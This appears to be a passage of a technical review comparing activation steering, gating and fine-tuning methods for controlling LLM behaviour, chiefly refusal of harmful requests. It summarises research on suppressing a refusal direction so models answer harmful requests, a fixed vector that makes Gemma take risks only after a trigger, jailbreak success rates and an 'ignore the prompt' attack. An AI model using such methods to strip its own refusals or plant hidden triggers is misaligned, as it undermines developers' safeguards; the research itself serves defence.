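Suppose a later layer contains a unit that adds max(0, g) to the refusal score, where g is −0.5 for the two burglary requests and −3 for the two harmless ones. Since g is negative for all four, the unit adds nothing. A fixed vector whose only effect is to raise g by 2 makes the unit add 1.5 for the burglary requests and still nothing for the harmless ones. The scores become +2.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −3.0, so the model gets all four right. Networks that train only their biases rely on the same mechanism.

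Here too, something has to distinguish between the requests, but in this case it is a unit inside the model, and the developer doesn't choose which units a steering vector affects. A vector computed as a difference of means would activate a suitable unit only by luck, but the developer can use training to search for a vector that activates one.

Wang and colleagues provide a real case of this, having used a fixed vector to teach Gemma 3 12B to take risks only after a trigger. They suggest that the trigger token's attention value happens to point in the direction of risk-taking, so the vector only has to make the last token attend to the trigger. The four-request proof therefore can't establish that a fixed vector will fail in a particular model, but it does show that success depends on what later layers do with the shift.

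### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a gate for refusal from two vectors and called the method CAST. A *behaviour vector* v makes the model refuse, and a *condition vector* c detects the kind of request:

h → h + f(s)·α·v

Here α sets the strength, and s measures how closely the activation h lies along c. The function f(s) is 1 if s passes a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which equals |c·h| / (|c||h|), so it depends on neither the length of h nor the sign of c·h. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a nonlinear function, tanh, to the projection.

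To find v, they combined each of 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal and 100 of a helpful answer. They averaged the model's activations over each opening and took the direction along which these averages varied most. To find c, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over the whole prompt and again took the direction of greatest variation.

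Lee and colleagues then used a search over the training prompts to choose the layer at which to check the condition, the threshold θ, and whether to steer when s is above or below θ. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, this led them to check the condition at layer 7 and steer when s was below 0.048. Once a request meets the condition, the model adds v at every later step of the response. They chose the strength and the layers for v by hand.

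They tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless instructions that they had not used to build the vectors. Fixed steering made the models refuse both kinds far more often. CAST mostly affected the harmful ones:

| Refusal rate (%) | Harmful, before | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, before | Harmless, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
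| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

This is good evidence that models represent the difference between these two sets of prompts in a form that a simple gate can use, but weaker evidence about harm in general. The harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection of everyday instructions, and few of them would resemble the lock question, a harmless request close to the boundary. The detector may also have learned differences in style between the harmful and harmless prompts. Adding more training examples soon stopped improving the results, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the method's reliance on what the model already represents.

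Other experiments suggest that a gate helps mainly by leaving alone text that needs no steering. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed steering, CAST and DSAS, which replaces the on-off gate with a detector's continuous output. Both gates reduced toxic text with less loss of fluency than fixed steering. *GAPS* then added a gate for each entry of the activation, so that steering changes an entry only if its current value is more typical of toxic text than of other text. With the loss of general ability held within a fixed limit, Gemma-3 4B produced toxic text 6.5% of the time without steering, 3.5% with DSAS and 0.5% with DSAS and the extra gates. When Hsu and colleagues measured only how well a model performed the target behaviour, DSAS did about as well as a fixed vector.

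### Contextual linear steering

Hsu and colleagues' own method, contextual linear activation steering or CLAS, learns how strongly to steer at each token:

h → h + (c·h + c₀)d

The direction d is fixed, while the *sensing vector* c and the constant c₀ come from training. CLAS is therefore a rank-one update plus a fixed vector, with no threshold. The strength can be negative, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

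Training has two stages. In the first, the developer labels up to 200 prompts by whether they contain some concept, records the activation at each prompt's last token, and fits a classifier at every layer to obtain d. In the second, the developer freezes the model and d, then trains c and c₀, starting from zero, on ten prompts with example responses. As in ordinary fine-tuning, they are trained to predict each next token of the response. In Llama 3.1 8B, this trains 4,097 numbers at each of 32 layers. At run time, the model recomputes the strength for every token at every layer.

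Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks with four models: Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1 (70 and 8 billion weights) and the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2. Some tasks concerned style, such as ornate vocabulary or positive sentiment. Others included step-by-step mathematics, translation, C++ programming, refusing toxic requests, and answering requests that the model would normally refuse. The test prompts didn't tell the model which behaviour to show. There were 50 per task, graded by another language model or by exact match. ReFT and LoRA were both of rank one, with LoRA applied to the last MLP matrix in each layer. Average accuracy on the 11 tasks was:

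| Method | Example responses | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 10 | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| CLAS | 10 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| LoRA | 10 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 56.8 |
| ReFT | 10 | 69.8 | 77.2 | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| CLAS | 100 | 88.6 | 90.8 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
| LoRA | 100 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| ReFT | 100 | 87.9 | 79.8 | 87.5 | 74.0 |

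CLAS clearly beat the fixed vector, which used the same directions. Its lead over LoRA and ReFT is harder to interpret, partly because CLAS also learned from the labelled prompts, which the fine-tuning methods didn't see. With ten examples, LoRA and ReFT also scored at most 2% on answering requests the model normally refuses, which lowered their averages considerably. Without that task, CLAS led LoRA by 7.5 points on Qwen and 10.5 on the largest Llama, but by only 0.6 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and it trailed by 4.1 on the smallest.

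With 100 examples, LoRA came within about a point of CLAS on the first two models and overtook it on the other two. With 450, LoRA's scores fell on all four models and CLAS led again, so the training settings may not have suited LoRA with that many examples. With 50 prompts per task, the standard error is up to about 7 points for a single task's score and about 2 points for an average over 11 tasks.

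Varying the strength helped most with avoiding repetition (93.8% for CLAS against 58.5% for the fixed vector, averaged over the models) and mathematics (76.0% against 42.0%). It made almost no difference to refusing toxic requests, where the fixed vector scored 95.0% and CLAS 94.5%. But every request in that task was meant to be refused, so the score did not penalise a vector that makes the model refuse everything.

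Hsu and colleagues then tested the models steered towards refusal on all 11 tasks, this time with instructions for each task in the prompt. Average accuracy fell by 3.5 to 30.5 points with CLAS and by 7.5 to 34.0 points with LoRA. The fixed vector lowered accuracy less than CLAS did on three of the four models. CLAS had made Llama 3.1 70B far less useful on ordinary requests, which lowered its accuracy by 88 points on multiple-choice questions and by 85 points on translation.

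The training examples probably explain this. They showed the model refusing, so nothing taught CLAS to keep the strength low when the model should answer. Similarly, if a developer trained on only the two burglary requests, a constant shift of 2 would fit them as well as a gate would. Even a method that can express a conditional rule therefore needs training data that includes requests to which the rule doesn't apply, unless the restriction is built into the method. *AlphaSteer* (2025) builds it in by learning refusal steering under a null-space constraint, which keeps the added vector close to zero for harmless activations.

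CLAS did learn to be selective when its training examples required it. Hsu and colleagues asked for a structured output containing a negative rewrite of a document, a positive rewrite and an exact copy. They used one direction per layer for both sentiments. No fixed strength produced both rewrites well, and large strengths broke the format. After training on ten examples, CLAS produced both rewrites and copied the document almost perfectly. Results were similar for simple and complex vocabulary and for wordy and brief versions. These tests show that a single strength wasn't enough for directions taken from a classifier, but they don't rule out using a fixed vector trained for the task, like the one that responded to a trigger in Gemma.

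### Exceptions and rules that combine facts

Safety policies often have more than one condition. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that check conversations against a policy, includes *exception rules*, which waive another rule in certain contexts, and *conditional rules*, which add a requirement when some condition applies. The benchmark puts the policy in the model's prompt and doesn't test steering. There appears to be no published test of steering on such policies.

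In principle, a simple gate can handle some exceptions. One example is a rule to refuse questions about drug doses unless the user is a pharmacist. Let x be 1 if the request is about a dose and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the user is a pharmacist and 0 otherwise. The model should refuse only when x is 1 and y is 0, the only case where x − y is above 0.5. If the model's activations represent both facts linearly, one direction is enough to detect dose questions from users who aren't pharmacists.

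A rule that depends on whether two facts match is harder to implement. Suppose an agent should stop if the user names one bank account and the screen shows another. Let x be 1 if the user names the business account and y be 1 if the screen shows it, with each 0 otherwise. The agent should stop when exactly one of them is 1. No single linear gate can implement this rule. The values of any linear function of x and y have the same sum over the two matching cases as over the two mismatched cases, so they can't be above a threshold in both mismatched cases and below it in both matching cases. Two gates can implement the rule if one steers when x − y is above 0.5 and the other steers when y − x is above 0.5. A nonlinear adapter or a change to earlier weights could also compute the mismatch.

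*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) presents a method that detects instructions an agent operating a graphical interface can't carry out, and steers the agent towards stopping. Whether an instruction is feasible usually depends on both the instruction and the screen, so the detector has to capture the relation between them.

Lee and colleagues used CAST to combine conditions. They made condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and planning crimes, and showed that a model could refuse requests that met either of two conditions. They also reversed the comparison so that the model refused everything except one category. This worked on four categories they had not used to build the vectors, including gambling and financial advice. It worked less well when the allowed category resembled others, so restricting a model to legal opinions was less effective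 than restricting it to hate speech, which is more distinct.

Lee and colleagues came closest to testing exceptions when they made a model refuse some categories of request while switching off its existing refusals in others. The rules could interfere with each other, and refusal in the new categories became less effective. An exception requires rules to interact, because the same request meets one condition for refusing and another for answering. Lee and colleagues did not measure how accurately a model handles such requests.

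Other methods combine behaviours instead of conditions. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) used CLAS to make models answer in a chosen language while showing a trait such as formality or refusal. They scored each response on both goals and, in most cases, on relevance, then took the harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low. Across nine models, fixed vectors averaged 49.6, separately trained gates 64.8, prompting 72.4 and jointly trained gates 82.5. Joint training helped because each gate could adjust to the other's changes to the activations.

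The single-behaviour gates they started from worked much worse without a penalty that pulled the gates' strengths towards a fixed value. The penalty keeps the strengths from shrinking to zero, but it also discourages the selectivity that a conditional rule needs. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) defines AND, OR and NOT for steering with matrices, but these operators also combine the concepts to steer towards and don't determine when to steer.

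A written instruction could state an exception directly. *DIAL* (2026) describes an adapter that takes an instruction and computes a steering direction and threshold for each token. The adapter leaves an activation unchanged if the activation has already passed the threshold. The evaluation covered writing styles, personas and instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a particular format. It didn't cover safety policies with exceptions.

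### Conversations with several turns

A behaviour may also have to last through a conversation. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. They compared a fixed vector with two gates. Both gates read p = d·h, the activation's component along the steering direction d, and act only if p is below a threshold m:

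move to a target value t: h → h + (t − p)d

reflect across the threshold: h → h + 2α(m − p)d

In the reflecting gate, α sets the strength, and the shift is small for tokens just below the threshold.

The honesty test used 20 five-turn conversations, and the compassion test used 40 ten-turn conversations. All three methods restored the intended behaviour throughout. The fixed vector caused the most repetition, and the reflecting gate caused the least. In the compassion test, text generated with the fixed vector also became less coherent over the ten turns, while text generated with the gates did not.

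These gates measure the same direction they steer along, so unlike a separate detector, they can't correct the order of requests along that direction. Suppose a developer used the target-value gate on the refusal scores of the four requests, with a threshold of −0.75 and a target of +1.0. The gate would make the model refuse the disguised burglary request, at −1.0, but also the cake recipe, at −3.0. Herbster and colleagues saw a related problem on Llama. Activations from ordinary benchmark questions fell near or below the honesty threshold, so the target-value gate steered them too and lowered the benchmark scores.

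*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a longer test of 20 turns with Qwen3-8B and five concepts. With its method, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80%. With the strongest other steering method, that share fell from 52% to 37%.

Both studies test whether a behaviour persists, but neither tests a rule that makes the right reply depend on an earlier turn, such as refusing a question about locks because the user has already mentioned planning a burglary. There appear to be no steering results for such rules, or for harmful requests that a user splits into harmless-looking parts across several turns.

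## How reliably each method hits its target, and the cost in quality

A method can produce the intended behaviour and still spoil the response. For example, a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge might mention the bridge in every sentence and never answer the user's question. A fair comparison therefore has to measure response quality as well as the behaviour. It should also use the same training examples for every method.

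### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind for two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are short descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to break activations down into many separate components. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses. Fine-tuning used only the responses that included the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction based on the concept's description.

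The test used ten general instructions per concept. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score 0. Each steering method was tried at 14 strengths on half of the instructions, and the best strength was then scored on the other half.

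Prompting averaged 0.894, ReFT 0.741, LoRA 0.615 and difference-of-means vectors 0.239. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.676, but it was tested only on 20 concepts and the smaller model. Fixed vectors trained by gradient descent came last, at 0.026.

Steering vectors did much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. Difference-of-means vectors had the highest detection score, 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear classifier scored 0.940 for detection, but steering along its direction scored only 0.098. A direction that detects harmful requests well may therefore work poorly for steering.

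AxBench has limited relevance to safety. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained and that its instructions were not designed to test particular concepts. Its tasks can also require unusual behaviour, such as mentioning apple trees in an answer about tax, whereas a chat model already refuses many harmful requests.

### How later work changed the ranking

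Much of the gap between vectors and the other methods came from training the vectors poorly. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training favours the response with the concept when the vector is added, and the other response when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. They also varied the vector's strength at random during training.

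At layer 20 of the 9B model, the trained vector in AxBench had scored 0.024. Random steering strengths and a thorough search for settings raised this to 0.788 with the ordinary training objective, and the new objective raised it to 0.892, so the training procedure mattered more than the objective. LoRA scored only 0.631 with the same objective, although it acted on four layers at rank 4. On Gemma-3-27B, with 100 concepts, the vector scored 1.269, LoRA 0.982 and prompting 1.547. Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search for settings might have helped LoRA.

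Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, overtook prompting by copying it. They ran a model on the same response with and without a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), reproduces this pattern with

h → h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·z

where z is the direction and α the overall strength. Like CLAS, the method of Hsu and colleagues, it computes a separate strength for each token. In the most successful version, training adjusts w, b and z at every layer until the activations match the prompted model's as closely as possible.

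| AxBench score, layer 20 concepts | Date | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Jan 2025 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | Jan 2025 | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference of means | Jan 2025 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained vector, one layer | Jan 2025 | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Trained vector, one layer, preference pairs | May 2025 | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA, preference pairs | May 2025 | 0.793 | 0.631 |
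| One vector per layer, copying a prompt | May 2026 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR at every layer, copying a prompt | May 2026 | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On the 9B model, most of the improvement came from training to copy the prompt's activations. One constant vector per layer scored 0.757 when trained only to make the example responses more likely, and 1.053 when trained to copy those activations. On the 2B model, changing the training objective made almost no difference. PSR scored higher than prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly, but its answers on the 2B model were noticeably less relevant.

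PSR did less well on format instructions that a program can check. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them with a prompt and at most 71.9% with steering, although steering did slightly better than prompting on Gemma-2-2B and clearly better on Mistral-7B. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as a request for three sections, and a single direction for "sections" can't convey the number. Combining a prompt with PSR at one layer worked better than prompting alone on all four models tested, reaching 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B.

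Other results put steering closer to fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues trained one vector per layer and a rank-8 LoRA update for each of 500 AxBench concepts on Gemma-2-2B. The vectors scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914, with LoRA's advantage mainly in relevance. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the judge saw shorter responses. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoder features could come close to AxBench's LoRA score if they were selected using labelled examples. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes a network that generates a steering vector from a written description. On descriptions not seen in training, its vectors beat the supervised steering baselines but scored slightly below prompting and the best fine-tuning method.

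The ranking also depends on the behaviour. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, prompting was still the strongest method on AxBench, but the paper's steering method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models.

A user can also weaken a prompt by telling the model to ignore it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this attack on prompts and vectors used to suppress 20 behaviours, such as following a simple formatting rule. On Gemma-3-27B, the vector scored 0.734, compared with 0.275 for a prompt placed before the user's message and 0.135 for one placed after it. In a separate suppression test without such attacks, prompting did better than steering, scoring 1.258 to 1.031. Neither test included LoRA, which a user also can't simply overrule with an instruction.

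### Side effects beyond the response

AxBench measures quality only on the steered response. Yang and colleagues trained their 23 methods on 72 pairs of responses per concept and added eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They averaged the eleven measures with equal weight.

By this standard, no activation steering method beat prompting on either Gemma-2 model. Some methods made the concept appear more strongly than prompting did, but all of them had larger side effects. On the 9B model, applying PSR at every layer raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range. Stronger steering generally increased both the effect and the side effects. Methods that trained the intervention usually balanced the two better than methods that extracted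 a direction from activations.

An equal-weight average may not reflect a developer's priorities, since it counts a small loss in arithmetic the same as a small loss in jailbreak resistance. Still, the result shows that PSR's lead on AxBench comes with losses that AxBench mostly doesn't measure.

### Separating preference from utility

When a strongly steered model produces a bad response, it can be hard to tell whether the steering failed to change the model's inclination or damaged its ability to write. Xu and colleagues measure the two separately. For each prompt they take a pair of matched answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review, and compute the probability that the model gives to each. They treat these probabilities as products:

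P(positive answer) = U × p

P(negative answer) = U × (1 − p)

Here p is the *preference*, the tendency towards the target, and U is the *utility*, the probability of giving a valid answer of either kind. Dividing one equation by the other removes U, and adding them removes p. The preference score is the log-odds of p, log(p / (1 − p)), and the utility score is the log-odds of U, log(U / (1 − U)).

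Suppose a model gives the positive review a probability of 0.03 and the negative one 0.01. Then p is 0.75 and U is 0.04. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.0009 and 0.0001, p rises to 0.9 while U falls to 0.001. The positive review is now more likely relative to the negative one, but the model is much less likely to write either.

The method assumes that preference and utility are independent. It also counts only the two chosen answers as valid, so a good review worded differently lowers U. Changes in U are therefore more informative than its level.

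Xu and colleagues applied this to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared vectors, LoRA and "local weight" training, which fine-tunes only the last matrix of the MLP. They multiplied each trained change by a strength m. The tasks were a test of psychopathic tendencies, questions about seeking power, and ten AxBench concepts.

All three methods produced similar curves. The preference score rose almost linearly with the strength m at low strengths, then the curve bent and flattened. Utility was highest near m = 0, fell as the strength grew in either direction, and then levelled off. Scaling a weight update up too far therefore damages the text much as an oversized vector does.

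Their explanation is that a trained model's activations normally stay in a limited region, and the later layers handle activations outside it poorly. They describe the decline with a factor

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p₀)

where m₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the normal region, and L and p₀ set how quickly performance declines. The utility score is then βD(m) + b, and the preference score is (αm + β)D(m) + b, with separately fitted constants. These curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases. But m₀, L and p₀ take different values for positive and negative m, so the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers. The good fit confirms the shape of the curves more than it confirms the explanation.

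Xu and colleagues also designed SPLIT, an objective that trains on both answers to preserve utility and adds a penalty whenever the preference score is below a chosen margin. The table gives the overall score, out of 2, on the ten AxBench concepts.

| Model and method | Ordinary fine-tuning objective | Preference pairs | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, local weights | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
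| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B, vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, local weights | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, vector | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

Difference-of-means vectors scored about 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen. On Gemma, scores depended more on the objective than on whether the method used a vector or a weight update. SPLIT did not always score highest, despite the paper's claim that it scored consistently higher. Ten concepts are also too few to separate scores that differ by 0.01 or 0.02. Xu and colleagues note that they left safety-critical content largely unexplored.

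### Subtracting two fine-tuned models

The methods so far extract a direction from activations or train one directly. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, take a direction from the weights instead. They first use a system prompt to make a model show a trait, such as sycophancy, on simple questions, and use another prompt to make it show the opposite. Then they remove the prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of responses with LoRA. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, the direction and the steered model are

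w = θ₊ − θ₋

θ → θ + k·w

where k sets the strength and can be negative. Subtraction should cancel what both copies learned, such as the length and format of the responses. The result is still a weight change, so its effect on an activation can vary with the input.

Fierro and Roger compared this *contrastive weight steering* with activation steering using persona vectors, which are difference-of-means vectors built from the same kind of data. On sycophancy questions that differed more from the training data than those in earlier evaluations, activation steering was weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone. When they steered models towards unethical choices, activation steering also made the final answer contradict the model's written reasoning more often than weight steering did.

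One experiment compared weight steering and activation steering with ordinary fine-tuning on a model that had been trained never to refuse school mathematics problems. The aim was to make the model refuse harmful questions phrased like mathematics problems, using only plainly harmful requests as examples. Weight steering worked, while activation steering with the same data didn't. Mixing the refusal examples into the mathematics training also generalised surprisingly far, so weight steering had no clear advantage over fine-tuning here. It may still be useful when a developer wants to adjust the strength afterwards or apply the change to another model fine-tuned from the same base.

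Fierro and Roger mainly compared weight changes with persona vectors and did not include the much stronger trained methods, such as PSR, so their results don't show that weight changes generalise better than all activation steering. They also checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. One reader replied to their post describing an informal test in which weight steering beat an engineered prompt but scored below eight activation steering methods.

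### Examples that move the wrong way

An average can improve even if a method backfires on many inputs. If a vector raises the target score by 2 points on six of ten prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other four, the average score rises by 0.8 even though it falls on 40% of the prompts.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that a vector's effect varied from input to input, and that spurious biases contributed substantially to this variation for some concepts. For example, a vector that partly encoded a preference for the answer "A" would seem to work when the target answer was "A" and to fail when it was "B".

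Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often vectors steer a model in the wrong direction. They built vectors from several types of prompt, using 250 training examples for each dataset, then tested on 500 others how far each vector shifted the model's scores towards the answer that showed the behaviour. The average shift was towards that answer for every type of prompt, but between 29% and 43% of the examples shifted away from it. On the six datasets that were hardest to steer, around half did. A shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the model's answer, so these figures overstate how often the visible behaviour reversed.

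*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also found that steering was more reliable when the training examples' activation differences pointed in similar directions. A second predictor of reliability was how well the activations for the two kinds of answer were separated. If the two groups overlap, moving an activation along the line between their averages may not take it from one group to the other.

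Some of the unreliability probably comes from extracting vectors instead of training them. When Gröger and colleagues compared the two on their nine behaviours, trained vectors averaged 0.68 and the best of six extraction variants averaged 0.17. Extraction nearly matched training on bullet points (0.88 against 0.89) but had almost no effect on whether models answered in French, where training scored 0.43. The figures of 29% to 43% may therefore not apply to trained vectors.

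Training the vector can't fix every failure. In another experiment, Gröger and colleagues taught models to sort made-up words into three classes by rules such as the first letter or the number of vowels. Before training, they checked whether a linear classifier could predict the right class from the unmodified model's activations. Trained vectors worked on new words only where the classifier did, and the two accuracies correlated at 0.98 across 24 combinations of rule and model. On the vowel rule, where guessing gives 33%, vectors reached 36% and 37% on two models, while rank-64 LoRA reached 52% and 55%. A developer could run a similar check before trying to steer, although a successful classifier doesn't guarantee that an extracted vector will work.

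Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable count of how many inputs LoRA or full fine-tuning shifts in the wrong direction. The closest comparison is Yang and colleagues' test of English-trained methods in four other languages. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B as changes, in points out of 2, from the unmodified model in the same language.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Share of overall gain kept |
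|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

LoRA and PSR kept the same share of their gain. Full fine-tuning kept less, although its figures cover only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the others. Changing the weights therefore didn't guarantee better generalisation. These figures are also averages, so a method that keeps 92% of its gain could still backfire on a sizeable minority of prompts.

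## Refusing harmful requests

Refusal suits activation steering better than most safety behaviours. A chat model already declines many harmful requests, so a steering vector only has to strengthen that behaviour. Whether the model refuses also depends heavily on a small part of its activation space.

### One refusal direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) built a difference-of-means vector from a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this vector made models refuse harmless instructions, and suppressing it made them answer harmful ones. They concluded that this one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

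Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found more directions that control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched for regions of activation space in which every vector controls refusal, and they found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A cone here is the set of vectors formed by combining a few perpendicular directions with positive weights.

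Recognising harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports a 2025 finding by Zhao and others that models represent harmfulness along one direction at the instruction and refusal along another at the tokens just after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains. A gate that reads the harmfulness signal could then restore the refusal.

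Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether different steering directions give finer control over refusal. They computed 11 directions from requests that a model should decline for different reasons, such as hate speech, professional advice, and questions too incomplete to answer. The directions were distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet steering three chat models along any of them had nearly the same effect. Stronger steering made the models refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests.

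At the strength reported for Gemma-2-9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. A developer would see lower rates with a milder vector, since this strength was close to the point where the model refuses everything. The model also already refused half of the harmless prompts by mistake before steering.

The choice of direction mainly changed how the refusals were worded. A direction taken from requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals stressing that the model isn't human, while one taken from hate speech led to moral judgements. A better direction therefore doesn't make a fixed vector selective. As with the four requests about burglary, locks and cake, selectivity has to come from a gate or a later layer that responds differently to the same shift.

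### Fixed and gated vectors under attack

*AlphaSteer* compares fixed steering, gated steering and a LoRA-based method on the same three chat models. Its own method computes the added vector with a matrix:

h → h + λΔPh

The matrix P removes the directions in which harmless activations are strongest and keeps the 60% in which they are weakest. A least-squares fit then chooses Δ so that ΔPh is close to a refusal vector r when h is the activation of a harmful request. Steering adds λΔPh to the activation, where λ sets the strength. Suppose that activations have two entries, that harmless requests have activations along (1, 0), and that a harmful request has the activation (1, 1). P keeps only the second entry, so steering adds nothing to the harmless activations at any λ. If Δ maps (0, 1) to r, steering adds λr to the harmful one.

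The fit used about 14,000 harmless prompts and 2,000 harmful ones, none of which used the test's attack methods. The test applied seven jailbreak methods to 100 harmful questions. Over-refusal was the share of 250 XSTest questions that the model failed to answer. These questions, such as how to kill a Python process, sound dangerous but are harmless. Circuit Breaker uses LoRA training to divert the internal activations that lead to harmful responses.

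| Method (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B: attack success | Qwen: over-refusal | Gemma 2 9B: attack success | Gemma: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 7.6 | 79.4 | 2.8 | 75.3 | 18.0 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 0.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.6 | 94.0 |
| CAST | 19.4 | 10.0 | 32.7 | 6.4 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
| AlphaSteer | 8.1 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 20.8 |
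| Circuit Breaker | 15.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 27.2 | 29.9 | 18.4 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 31.4 | 10.0 | – | – | – | – |

For three of the Llama results, the paper's reported average over the seven attacks differs by up to 2.6 points from the average of its individual scores, but the ranking is the same with either average.

The fixed vector stopped almost every attack, but it made Llama and Gemma refuse nearly all the XSTest questions. Qwen refused fewer of them, but its accuracy on a sample of GSM8K problems fell from 96% to 1%. With CAST, the gated method by Lee and colleagues, none of the models solved any GSM8K problems, because the gate's values for mathematics fell within the range that triggers refusal. CAST had seldom refused everyday instructions in their own tests, so a gate that works on one kind of harmless text can fail on another.

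AlphaSteer's matrix kept GSM8K accuracy within 3 points of the original models, and within 5 points when its harmless training data included no mathematics. Circuit Breaker lowered accuracy from 81% to 48% on Llama and from 96% to 17% on Qwen. These losses are large enough to suggest that its settings didn't suit these models.

With the same amount of data, refusal fine-tuning took 20 minutes on Llama, while AlphaSteer took 90 seconds. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 27%. *AlphaSteer* describes the fine-tuning baseline in only a few lines, so it is hard to judge how much better a carefully tuned version would do.

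Gated refusal can be sensitive to the steering strength. Against one attack that scrambles the text of a request, Llama with AlphaSteer refused 18% of requests at a strength of 0.45 and 84% at 0.5. Against an attacker who had full access to the steering and optimised the prompt against it, it refused 95.5% of requests, compared with 79.5% for a fixed vector and 57.5% without steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that its method, DSAS, gave a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B.

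### Learned safety prompts

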